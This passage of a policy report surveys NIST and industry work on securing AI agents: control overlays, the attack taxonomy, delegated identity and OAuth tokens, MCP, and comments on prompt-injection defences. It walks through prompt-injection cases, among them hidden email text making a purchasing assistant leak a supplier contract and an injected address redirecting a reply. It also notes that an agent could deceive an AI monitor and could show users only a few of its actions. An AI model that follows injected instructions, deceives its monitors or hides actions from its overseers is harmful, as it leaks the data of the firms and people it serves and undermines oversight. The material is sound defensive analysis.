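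A second area of work concerns open protocols, the shared formats agents use to reach tools and one another. NIST looks for what keeps protocols from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects. A weakness in a popular protocol affects every product that uses it, so spending on protocol security could protect many firms that never read any guidance.

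The research strand covers how to verify agents' identities and test their security. The identity work includes a concept paper and a series of posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST also wants its security tests to inform "consumer comparison". This could help a small firm compare two assistants before buying one, but the scores would have to cover whole products with stated settings.

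NIST consistently presents security as a way to spread the use of agents. It planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back AI adoption in particular industries. Security and adoption usually fit together, because buyers avoid products they don't trust. They conflict when the safest choice is to leave a system unconnected, as the British and allied cyber agencies sometimes advise. NIST may find it harder to give that advice through a programme meant to promote adoption, especially when the harm would fall on patients or customers rather than the firm that wants the agent.

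### From a general catalogue to an overlay

NIST's main list of safeguards is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. It has more than a thousand entries, counting optional enhancements, grouped into 20 families such as access control and incident response. A typical entry states a requirement, with blanks for details such as how often to do something, explains its purpose and lists related controls.

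Organizations apply only part of the catalogue. A federal agency first rates a system by how much harm a breach could do, then starts from a ready-made selection of controls for low, moderate or high impact. It then tailors the selection by dropping controls that do not apply, adding any that are missing and filling in the details the controls leave blank.

A control overlay does this tailoring once for a whole kind of system. It describes the system and what could go wrong with it, selects the controls that matter, fills in some of their blanks and explains what general terms mean in that setting. Without an overlay, each organisation that connects a model to its mail has to interpret the catalogue itself, and many will get it wrong in the same way.

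NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes planned overlays meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in AI systems. The overlays will cover components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings, and will draw on NIST's guidance on secure development, its draft guidance on misuse and its taxonomy of attacks.

### An illustration: least privilege for an office assistant

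The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, requires organisations to allow users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the access necessary for their assigned tasks. An assistant that works from an employee's account is a process acting on her behalf, so AC-6 already applies to it. But "assigned tasks" could mean either the employee's job, which includes reading supplier contracts, or what she has just asked the assistant to do.

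The right-hand column of this table illustrates how an overlay could adapt AC-6 and three of its enhancements, but it is not NIST's text.

| Entry | General requirement | Illustrative version for an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Users and processes acting for them get only the access that assigned tasks need | The task is the employee's current request. A request to summarise mail gives read access to the mailbox and nothing else |
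| AC-6(7), review of privileges | The organisation reviews the privileges of certain roles at an interval it chooses | Review the assistant's tools and folders every three months, and before anyone adds a tool |
| AC-6(8), privilege levels for code | Certain software must not run with more privileges than the person using it | Once an outsider's text enters the session, the assistant has fewer privileges than the employee: it cannot open contracts or write to new addresses |
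| AC-6(9), logging | The organisation logs the use of privileged functions | Opening a contract and sending mail outside the company count as privileged. The log also records which messages the model had read |

AC-6(8) shows why copying the catalogue unchanged is not enough. The control is written to stop programs from giving users extra powers. In the attack on the purchasing assistant, the software never had more access than the employee, but a stranger was able to use her legitimate access. The firm could therefore have complied with AC-6(8) and still lost the contract.

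An overlay could also change which organisations have to consider least privilege. The catalogue's standard selection of controls for low-impact systems leaves out AC-6, the least privilege control, and none of the three standard selections includes AC-6(8). An office that rated its mail assistant as low impact could therefore skip least privilege unless an overlay added it.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. This is simple if the employee presses a button marked "summarise my mail", because the developer can attach a fixed set of permissions to the button. It is harder if she types her own request, because the system then has to work out which permissions the request needs. It could use a separate model that sees only her request, not the mail, or it could ask her to confirm.

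A control like this is also easier to test than a model's resistance to injection. An assessor can bypass the model and ask the software for the supplier contract during a session that should cover only mail. If the software refuses, no wording in an email can open the contract by that route. The assessor would still have to test other routes, such as a search tool that shows extracts from files, and other sessions where the permissions should differ. But each test gives a yes-or-no result that stays valid when the vendor changes the model, as long as the software around it stays the same.

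Least privilege offers less protection when the task is broad. If the employee asks the assistant to "deal with my mail", the assistant may need nearly every tool. The overlay would then need a second control from the catalogue, on information flow, to keep anything from the contracts folder inside the company. Least privilege also does not stop an injection that stays within the mailbox, such as one that makes the assistant leave an urgent message out of a summary. Preventing this depends partly on the model.

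### Where the overlay project stands

NIST (2025) announced the project on 14 August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, with a concept paper and a Slack channel that anyone interested could join. It proposed five use cases:

- Generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- Predictive AI
- A single agent
- Several agents working together
- Controls for AI developers

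In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI before a workshop and asked for comments by 13 February. On 20 October it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, because of the September executive order, but did not change the documents it had already issued. Fourteen months after the project's launch, the predictive AI outline was still the only overlay text available, and the single-agent and multi-agent overlays remained proposals.

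Predictive AI models produce a score, label or forecast, such as the chance that a customer will miss a payment. Banks and insurers have used them for years, so their risks are well understood, which may be why NIST began with them. Some of the work will carry over, such as controls on who can change training data or copy a model's weights. Much less of it will help with the purchasing assistant, because a model that only returns a credit score can't read email or send files.

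The division into use cases may also cause confusion later. Vendors often sell a product that can send mail and change calendars as an "assistant", but it is an agent under NIST's definition because its actions have lasting effects. A firm that relied on the vendor's label could pick the overlay for language-model assistants and miss the controls on tools. A short test at the start of each overlay, based on what the system can do, would prevent this.

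### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also preparing more general guidance, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596), and released a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile covers securing AI systems and using AI to improve security elsewhere. It follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary list of results that an organisation's security work should achieve, from governance to recovery after an attack. A profile selects and explains those results for a particular purpose.

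One such result is that the organisation manages access for people and software according to least privilege, but the framework doesn't prescribe how. A company's board could use the profile to ask whether anyone manages the mail assistant's access. The administrator who has to change the settings would need something closer to the overlay.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that more than 6,500 people contributed to the draft over a year. It also quotes Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at AppOmni, criticising the draft for lacking guidance on complex systems in which one AI directs another or an agent uses other AI tools. AppOmni has an interest in the subject because it sells application security, but the gap matters because an injection can enter such a system through an agent that reads web pages and reach one that can make payments. A list of results for "the AI system" does not specify which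 agents should trust which others.

NIST circulated the text for comment on its direction before writing a first full public draft, so an omission at this stage is easy to correct. The detail might also fit better in the planned overlay for multi-agent systems. But ten months later that overlay was still only a proposal, which left organisations with little guidance from NIST on how to connect agents safely.

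### A common vocabulary for attacks

Controls and tests need agreed names for the attacks they address. Otherwise, a vendor may claim protection against "prompt injection" and mean only hostile requests typed by users, while its customer assumes the claim also covers hostile email. NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for this purpose. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

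For predictive AI, the 2025 edition covers deceptive inputs, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, it adds supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, and misuse. It also covers agent security, as one topic among several. For each kind of attack, it describes possible countermeasures and their limitations.

On 9 November 2026 NIST issued a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), numbered SP 2400-102. Its authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and the corresponding countermeasures, which were only one topic in the 2025 edition. The draft also adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general index of attacks. Comments are open until 18 December.

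NIST designed the taxonomy's index so that other documents can refer to a precise entry. If the taxonomy had separate entries for instructions hidden in emails and instructions hidden in tool descriptions, a test report could state which of the two it covered, and an overlay could list the controls that address each. The purchasing firm could then see that its vendor had tested the assistant against malicious emails but not against malicious tool descriptions. Readers of most published injection tests now have to work this out from the description of the experiment.

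A taxonomy cannot show how likely an attack is or how well a countermeasure works in a particular product. It can also encourage people to defend only against the attacks it lists, and a vendor that covered every entry in the index could still be open to new ones. The index will be most useful for finding what a test left out.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the process

The shared terms have begun to spread. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) reuses much of the January request's definition of an agent, replacing "AI" with "SI", and links its advice to the Cybersecurity Framework. With a shared definition, people who write controls, run tests and investigate incidents can at least be sure they mean the same kind of system.

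Reusing the catalogue has practical advantages. Federal agencies already apply SP 800-53, so their staff know how to document a control like AC-6 and their auditors know how to check it. Adding an AI assistant to that routine is far easier than starting a separate one. The catalogue also covers things that a document about AI might omit, such as backups and the removal of old accounts. The risk is that existing controls pass the usual checks without stopping the new attack, as AC-6(8) would for the purchasing assistant. The value of the overlays will therefore depend mostly on how far they reinterpret the controls they select.

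The process is slow. CAISI published its hijacking tests in January 2025. NIST asked for comments on agent security a year later, and by late October 2026 it had no draft overlay for agents. By then, two other American agencies had joined in the allied guidance on agents. Part of the delay comes from NIST's open process of workshops, discussion drafts and comment periods, which takes months but brings in people who know where a control would fail in practice.

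NIST has also given a more fundamental reason why guidance on AI security will never be finished. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says the new proof supports a security model in which organisations keep monitoring and updating their AI systems. The details of the incident practices are likewise expected to change with new technical solutions.

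If guidance will need revision anyway, a rough overlay for agents in 2026 would probably have helped more than a polished one in 2028. The delay does less damage to controls than it would to a list of attacks, because controls go out of date more slowly. A rule that an AI system summarizing mail needs no access to contracts will still be sound when today's models are obsolete, while attack examples from early 2025 are already mostly of historical interest.

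NIST treats voluntary guidance as part of its method because it wants its guidelines to feed into industry-led standards. Companies are more likely to follow standards they helped to write. But the organisations that most need the advice often have no staff to read it.

The number of documents makes that reading harder. The January request alone cited seven earlier NIST texts, from the AI Risk Management Framework to a blog post on hijacking. The table lists the work relevant to agents that NIST has added or begun since August 2025.

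| Document or project | What it provides | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays (COSIS) | Controls selected and adapted from SP 800-53 | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026; agent overlays planned |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Security results to aim for | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-5 | Summary of comments on agent security | Published, May 2026 |
| Agent identity project | Work on how agents identify themselves and get access | Concept paper open for comment until April 2026; blog series under way in October |
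| Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Ten voluntary practices, mainly for training and testing agents | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| IR 8621 | Findings of a workshop on AI incidents | Published, November 2026 |
| Attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | Names for attacks and countermeasures | Draft, November 2026 |

The documents do different jobs, so the overlap is less wasteful than it looks from the list. The bigger difficulty is that they depend on one another while they are all changing. NIST planned the overlays around the 2025 taxonomy, and a new edition of the taxonomy is now in draft. The incident practices build on NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists among the documents to update. Some titles now use "SI" and others "AI" for the same thing, which makes them harder to search for.

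The map between the documents that industry has requested would be easy to produce and would help. But for a firm with a mail assistant, the most useful document would be a single-agent overlay that specifies the permissions. Until NIST drafts one, the firm can apply AC-6 on its own. To do so, it has to decide that "assigned tasks" means the employee's latest request, and then find out whether its vendor's software can enforce that.

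## Identity, permissions and connection protocols for agents

A firm can limit its AI assistant to the current task only if its other software can distinguish the assistant from the employee it works for. Often the software can't, because the employee has given the assistant her own password or a token, a string of characters that a program sends to a server instead of a password. Since both then use the same account, the server can't set tighter limits for the assistant than for her, and it logs everything the assistant does as her work.

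For more than a decade, developers have had good methods for giving a program limited access. NIST is now working out how to apply these methods to agents.

### Borrowed passwords and tokens

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by a group of identity specialists, calls agents' use of people's credentials the most pressing threat to agent systems. It gives no incident counts to support that ranking, but its examples come from work where records matter. At private equity firms, assistants research possible acquisitions by logging in to email and document systems as one of the partners. At insurers, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a customer disputes one of those decisions, the insurer's log can't show whether a person or the agent made it.

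Borrowed credentials also weaken security tools designed for accounts used by one person with steady habits. Suppose the purchasing employee opens forty files on a normal day and her AI assistant opens four thousand. The security team will probably raise the alarm threshold to stop the false alerts, and a thief with her password could then copy thousands of files unnoticed. Changing the password to cut off a misbehaving assistant would also lock her out.

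People share credentials mostly because it is quick. The group reports that companies give their identity teams days, rather than months, to connect an agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes a similar rush. The fastest way to get an agent working is often to use an API key, a fixed string that gives anyone who has it broad access to a service. Developers leave these keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them. Some developers have had little choice but to use keys, since in March most AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them for direct access to their models.

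An agent that runs on an employee's computer raises the same problem even if nobody gives it a password. It usually runs under her account, so it can open her files and use websites where she is already logged in. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which they can reach only what the firm allows.

### Delegated access, step by step

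Suppose the purchasing firm sets up its assistant properly. It first registers the assistant as a separate entity in its directory. Whenever the assistant's software starts, it has to prove that it is the registered program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running programs cryptographic identities, so the assistant doesn't need a stored password that someone could copy. Software that implements SPIFFE, such as SPIRE, checks details like which machine the program is running on, then issues a short-lived document that other systems can verify.

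The employee signs in through OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming who a user is. She types her password on the firm's own login page. The login server then sends the assistant a signed statement of who she is, so the assistant never sees the password.

When she asks for a summary of her mail, the assistant's software requests permission to read it. This step uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts. She approves the request on a screen, unless the firm has approved such requests in advance. An authorization server, which handles permissions for the firm, then issues an access token. The table shows what the token could contain.

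| Field | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | The purchasing employee | Limits access to what she may see |
| Agent | The mail assistant | Lets servers and logs tell the assistant from her |
| Audience | The mail server | Makes the token useless at the shared drive |
| Scope | Read messages | Rules out sending and deleting |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy works |

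OAuth does not require all these fields, so the firm has to choose a token format that names both the user and the agent.

The assistant's software attaches the token to its request for the mail. The mail server checks the signature to detect any tampering, then checks each field. The token never needs to be in the model's input, where a hidden instruction could get the model to copy it into an email.

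Finally, the servers log the access under both names. The OpenID group recommends recording who issued the token, which agent received it, on whose behalf, for what and for how long, along with the tool's final decision. An investigator could then see that the assistant opened a file under a permission the employee had granted two minutes earlier. The list does not include what the model had read beforehand, so the firm would have to log that separately to find the stranger's email.

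### How long and how narrow

The group found a production system whose tokens lasted four months, and recommends that tokens for most agent operations last only minutes. A thief could use a four-month token about 17,000 times as long as a ten-minute one. But many systems also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the assistant keeps a refresh token after finishing the summary, the short expiry does little to end its access, so the firm needs to cancel the refresh token as well.

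Most tokens work for anyone who presents them. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Traditional scopes can also be too coarse. A "read messages" scope may give an assistant access to ten years of mail when the employee only wanted a summary of this morning's. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let software request more exact permissions, such as paying one supplier up to a stated amount. The tool has to interpret and enforce these details, which means extra work for both its developer and the assistant's.

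### What MCP does and leaves open

The assistant may connect to its tools through MCP, the open connection standard. OAuth is MCP's main method for authorizing agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a NIST concept paper. MCP follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, which combines years of security fixes in one document.

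In MCP, the program that offers tools is called a server. Under the November 2025 specification, a protected server on a network identifies the authorization server for the assistant's software to use. The software requests a token for that particular MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for any other. The MCP server must not pass this token on to the mail system behind it. It needs a separate one, so a careless or malicious tool maker can't reuse the employee's permission elsewhere.

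However, the specification makes authorization optional, so a developer can publish a server that accepts requests from anyone who can connect to it. Servers that run on the employee's own computer usually don't use this OAuth process and take credentials from their local settings, which may mean a long-lived API key in a file.

MCP also lets whoever builds the server choose its scopes. A mail server could have separate scopes for reading and sending, or a single scope for both. With a single scope, the purchasing firm could follow every authorization rule in the protocol and still have to give its assistant permission to send mail to get a summary.

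A feature called elicitation lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. A tool might ask which of two suppliers the user meant, but a malicious one could ask for the user's password. According to NIST's August post, the MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way. The firm still has to protect itself against developers who ignore the warning.

### Several agents, several users

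Delegation becomes harder when the assistant passes work to another agent. Suppose the employee asks when an order will arrive. Her assistant sends the question to a logistics agent, which passes it to a tracking agent, which queries the carrier's system. The carrier may see only the tracking agent's name, not who made the original request or what she allowed.

The OpenID group recommends that each agent exchange its token for a narrower one before passing on the work. The logistics agent would receive permission to look up one order and could not give the tracking agent any broader permission. Developers are working on a format called transaction tokens, which would identify the original user and purpose throughout the chain. In March the group said that few systems had adopted it.

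Shared assistants raise a different problem. The group gives the example of an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different access rights. OAuth doesn't settle whose rights apply, because it normally assumes that one person grants access to one program. If the agent may open only what all twelve members can open, adding a trainee could make it nearly useless. If it may open anything that at least one member can, the trainee could ask it for the director's files. If it uses the rights of whoever made the latest request, it would have to hide its answers to the director from the other eleven members, who can read the same channel.

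Developers also haven't settled what counts as the same agent. Two assistants built on the same model can behave very differently if one has instructions to summarise and the other to negotiate. The OpenID group argues that an agent's identity should cover its instructions as well as its software. A firm could then withdraw its approval when someone rewrites the instructions, but small edits are so common that applying the rule strictly would require constant reapproval.

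*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper on which the group's submission builds, treats delegated authority and access control at scale as long-term questions. These questions don't have to be answered before an organization uses a single assistant to read one employee's mail.

### NIST's identity project

Booth and colleagues work with NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to how it did so. Their concept paper, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, proposed a demonstration of identity controls for agents. It asked questions in six groups:

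- Use cases: what organisations do with agents, and how agents differ from other software.
- Identification: what information an agent's identity should include, and whether it should last beyond one task.
- Authentication: how an agent proves its identity, and how to issue, replace and cancel its keys.
- Authorization: how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.
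- Auditing: how to keep logs that nobody can alter and that link each action to the person who authorized it.
- Prompt injection: how to prevent it and how to limit the damage afterwards.

Checking an employee's access to each file separately can miss information that becomes sensitive only in combination. For example, a purchasing employee may be allowed to see each supplier's prices and contract end dates. An assistant that combines them could produce a list of suppliers the firm plans to drop, which she may have no right to see.

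The proposed examples are agents for everyday office work, security teams and software development. The office example is similar to the purchasing assistant because it covers agents that use several data sources to carry out employees' requests.

The project would initially cover only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though they leave room for public-facing and personal agents in later work. This is a sensible place to start, because a firm can't make outsiders register their agents. But this scope leaves out a supplier's agent that negotiates prices with the firm and a customer's agent that shops on its website.

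External agents are harder to handle. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, summarising comments from an industry group called the Better Identity Coalition, points out that websites' bot detection mainly blocks automation and cannot recognise an agent that a customer has authorised. If agents work only when customers hand over their passwords, many customers will do so. Fisher and Galluzzo therefore argue that the secure method for consumers also has to be the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, which develops ways to log in without passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

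The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The demonstration was still being planned then. Meanwhile, NIST has published related advice. The August post drew on the public comments and argued that firms can use short-lived, narrow tokens without waiting for new standards. On 27 October, Booth and three colleagues published design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities.

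On 15 September NIST (2026) also announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines apply to more than agents, but agents make token protection more urgent because they carry tokens between many tools, and a token could leak at any of them. Better token protection would not have protected the supplier contract, because the stranger did not need to steal a token.

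### Who governs the protocols

No government maintains any of the six main candidate standards that Booth and colleagues listed. The table shows what each could do for an agent and who maintains it.

| Standard | Possible use | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connect an agent to tools and data | Agentic AI Foundation |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Grant limited access | Internet Engineering Task Force |
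| OpenID Connect | Confirm who the user is | OpenID Foundation |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identify the running program | Cloud Native Computing Foundation |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove an agent's accounts across systems | Internet Engineering Task Force |
| Next Generation Access Control | Set detailed rules based on attributes of users and data | INCITS, a US standards committee |

Anthropic created MCP and transferred it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the Agentic AI Foundation with support from other large technology companies. Its board controls the budget and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the specification. Competitors therefore no longer depend on a standard owned by Anthropic. Anyone can propose changes to the specification, but the transfer did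 not give the public a formal say.

The people who write the protocol also build products with it, so they notice quickly when a rule doesn't work. But they have a reason to make connections easy to set up, and developers in a hurry often skip safeguards that the specification makes optional. Identity vendors have a commercial interest in the outcome too.

Public bodies can influence how organisations use the protocols. The OAuth standard lets tokens carry an expiry time but doesn't set a maximum lifetime. The OpenID group wants any NIST guidance on agents to include one. NIST could also test whether products from different companies enforce the same limits. It plans to pass its findings from the demonstration to the standards bodies. Agencies could then refuse to buy tools that leave authorization switched off.

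In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Without one, each pair of agencies may need its own arrangement for identifying the agents that send requests between them.

### Valid credentials in a hijacked agent

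Identity controls would help the purchasing firm only in some cases. Suppose it had adopted all the controls above before the stranger's email arrived. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the assistant could not have retrieved the supplier contract from the shared drive, because its token would have worked only for reading mail.

Suppose she had asked the assistant to "deal with my mail" and had allowed it to open files and send messages. Every check would succeed, because the assistant would be the registered program, she would have authorized it, and its tokens would be recent and meant for the right servers. DPoP would make no difference, because the assistant would be using its own key. The drive would release the contract, the mail server would send it, and the log would accurately show the assistant acting on her behalf.

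Several readers raised this problem in comments on the August post. One wrote that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that a firm authorizes an agent once, but the agent may later switch tools or find another route to its goal. The agent may have permission for each step and still produce a result the user never wanted.

Supporters of identity controls reply that narrow permissions limit the harm. SpruceID, which sells identity technology, argues that a well-built boundary restricts what an agent can do even after an injection succeeds. The mail summary case supports this, because the refusal did not depend on the model noticing the attack.

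The strength of this reply depends on who can expand the agent's permissions. The OpenID group recommends zero standing privilege, which means an agent has no permanent access and receives each permission only when a task needs it. If the model determines what the task needs, a hijacked model can request access to the contract. The authorization server might then issue a narrow, short-lived and correctly logged token that still serves the stranger. The decision to grant access has to rest on the employee's request or on rules the firm set earlier, and text from the email must not influence it.

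Asking the employee to approve each new permission works only if she reads the requests. Attackers already send people repeated login approval requests until someone accepts one. The OpenID group prefers policies that people set in advance and the authorization system enforces. The firm could allow the assistant to read mail at any time, require approval before it opens a contract, and forbid it to send contracts outside the company. The employee would then get few enough requests to read them.

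Narrow permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An assistant allowed both to read mail and to send it could, if hijacked, forward confidential messages to a stranger. An authorization server that checks each request separately may not catch this, so the firm would still need a rule governing where data can flow.

Identity controls make a leak easier to deal with even when they don't stop it. If the assistant has its own identity, the firm can cancel its access at once while the employee keeps working. The firm can also find the other files the assistant opened and avoid blaming the employee for the assistant's actions. Someone still has to be responsible for the permissions, and Enterprise Security Tech quotes one commentator, Surace, who wants every agent to have a human owner. At the purchasing firm, the owner would have had to decide whether "deal with my mail" should ever include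 access to the contracts folder.

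## What industry asks governments to do

Companies that build and sell connected AI systems want the US government to help secure those systems, but most don't want binding rules. They mainly ask for guidance, research, tests and common terminology. The fullest record of these requests is the set of comments NIST received in March 2026 on the security of AI agents.

### From the Action Plan to agents

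The consultation on the AI Action Plan, a year earlier, covered all areas of AI policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about export controls, energy supply and government use of AI in their submissions. Anthropic also asked the government to test powerful models and help protect AI laboratories from theft. The plan took up both requests.

Some later commenters complained that AI security work pays too little attention to the systems in which models run. In *AI agents are handling real money*, a summary of its comments to NIST, the blockchain company Consensys says debate has largely focused on risks in the model. It thinks the main danger of agents is the abuse of authority that people have delegated to them. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, write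 that NIST's guidance on secure development for generative AI covers how to build a model but not how to deploy or operate an agent.

Both criticisms apply to the Action Plan, though neither is aimed at it. Siskind and colleagues ask CISA to immediately launch the AI information-sharing centre included in the plan.

### Who answered NIST

More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, counted just over 80 of the comments as substantive and summarised them in June. Its summary is useful for seeing who agrees with whom, but it doesn't explain how it chose the 80 or how many commenters held each view. The main groups asked for different things:

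- Model developers wanted research and better tests. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers support, asked for research on prompt injection and for attack tests in highly realistic production environments. Anthropic wanted new definitions of a security incident, because the federal ones don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was given.
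- Cloud providers wanted NIST to build on what it has. Amazon and Microsoft both asked for additions to existing frameworks, and Microsoft shared Anthropic's concern about incident definitions.
- Security and identity vendors recommended controls similar to their own products. Okta, which sells login systems, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Elastic proposed a security centre that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and reverses their actions.
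- Banks wanted to know more about what they buy. They asked for standard information from vendors and worked examples of secure connections between companies.
- Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that allows for different levels of risk. The Consumer Technology Association supported its case with a forecast of $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

Some answers misread the question. NIST had asked how to reverse an agent's unwanted actions through "undoes, rollbacks, or negations". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took "negations" to mean the way models handle negative words, and "rollbacks" to mean returning the AI to an earlier state, which would not cancel an order the agent had already placed.

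### A layer of rules outside the model

Many commenters agree that model training alone can't secure an agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". Several companies want at least one layer of ordinary software outside the model to enforce fixed rules. Perplexity, an AI search company whose agents have millions of users, makes the most detailed case for this. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of the company's filing, goes through the defences in the order an attack meets them.

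Filters scan for hostile text before the model reads it. Because hostile text is rare, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 99% of hostile emails but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million emails, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged email in a hundred would be an attack. If a firm deleted every flagged email, it would lose thousands of ordinary messages. If it asked employees to check them all, the employees would soon stop looking carefully.

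Models can also be trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above outside text. This helps but gives no guarantee. Models tend to give more weight to recent text, so a late instruction can override an earlier one. Newer models follow the hierarchy better, but most tests of it use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to answer in capital letters.

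The last layer is software that applies the same rules whatever the model outputs. It might allow only listed tools, limit the number of payments or deletions, or check the details of each tool call before running it. Li and colleagues say companies already use such controls widely, so firms don't need to wait for new research.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, shows why the details of a tool call matter. It describes an agent that fixes its plan before reading any outside text. The agent will read Bob's email, write a reply and send it to Bob. A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, but the agent has to take Bob's address from the email, and the hidden text supplies the attacker's address instead. The agent follows its plan exactly and sends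 the reply to the attacker. A simple rule that replies may go only to approved contacts would stop this.

The rule would not stop a hidden instruction from distorting a summary, so Hayum and colleagues recommend human review for such cases. Li and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance every legitimate sequence of actions for an agent that accepts open-ended requests.

Commenters disagree about how much to rely on AI-based defences alongside fixed rules. CCIA compares fixed rules to a car's seatbelts and brakes, and AI-based defences to a driver who notices a hazard. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, accepts AI monitors only as a supplement to fixed rules (Mallah, 2026, *NIST RFI Response*). It argues that an agent that can deceive a person might also deceive another model, whereas a fixed rule "cannot be deceived because it does not reason".

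Mallah is right that persuasion doesn't work on a fixed rule, but an attacker can still find an action that the rule's author forgot to cover. Fixed rules and AI monitors therefore work well together if the rules' prohibitions are final. A monitor could block a suspicious action that the rules allow, but it should never be able to permit one that they forbid.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

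Commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation, and monitoring agents while they run. CCIA argues for least privilege on the grounds that an agent whose job is to read reports shouldn't be able to write or delete them. Isolation limits the damage if an agent still goes wrong. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for running each agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Containers are a lighter alternative, but they share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core could let an agent out of its container.

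Li and colleagues support least privilege but warn against dividing permissions too finely. A firm with hundreds of small permissions may struggle to write the rules correctly or keep them up to date. They suggest starting with roles, as companies already do for staff, and adding a limit on the total risk an agent may take. A purchasing agent could have one role that lets it order supplies up to a daily spending limit. This is easier to manage than approving every item separately, although someone still has to decide how much risk each action carries.

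Most companies want human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign, which makes software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. CCIA would require approval for financial transfers and system changes but not for looking up information, since approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval only above a level of risk that the user has set, and sending periodic summaries of everything else, so that requests are few enough for people to read.

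These proposals have two weaknesses. Looking up information isn't always low-risk. The assistant at the purchasing firm, for example, had to look up the supplier contract before it could leak it. Approval also gives little protection if the agent chooses which actions to show the user. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, which gives only an illusion of oversight. They want developers to build sensible checkpoints into their products by default, because most users will never set up their own.

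### Voluntary guidance and measurable outcomes

Most groups want NIST to extend its frameworks, which companies already know. BSA, which represents software companies, wants to modernise traditional defences without replacing them (BSA, 2026). Regulated companies also want to avoid two sets of guidance that might conflict.

Trade associations also want the guidance to remain voluntary. TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, argues that developers are still discovering the best safeguards and that early mandates could "freeze security approaches in place". This concern is reasonable for rules that specify a particular technique. It applies less to least privilege, which computer scientists had formulated by 1975 and which almost every group of commenters supports.

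TechNet and CCIA both want the government to define outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them. TechNet's examples of outcomes include preventing unauthorised tool calls, recording an agent's actions and being able to reverse those actions. A company could meet these goals with simpler controls for an agent that drafts advertisements than for one that moves money.

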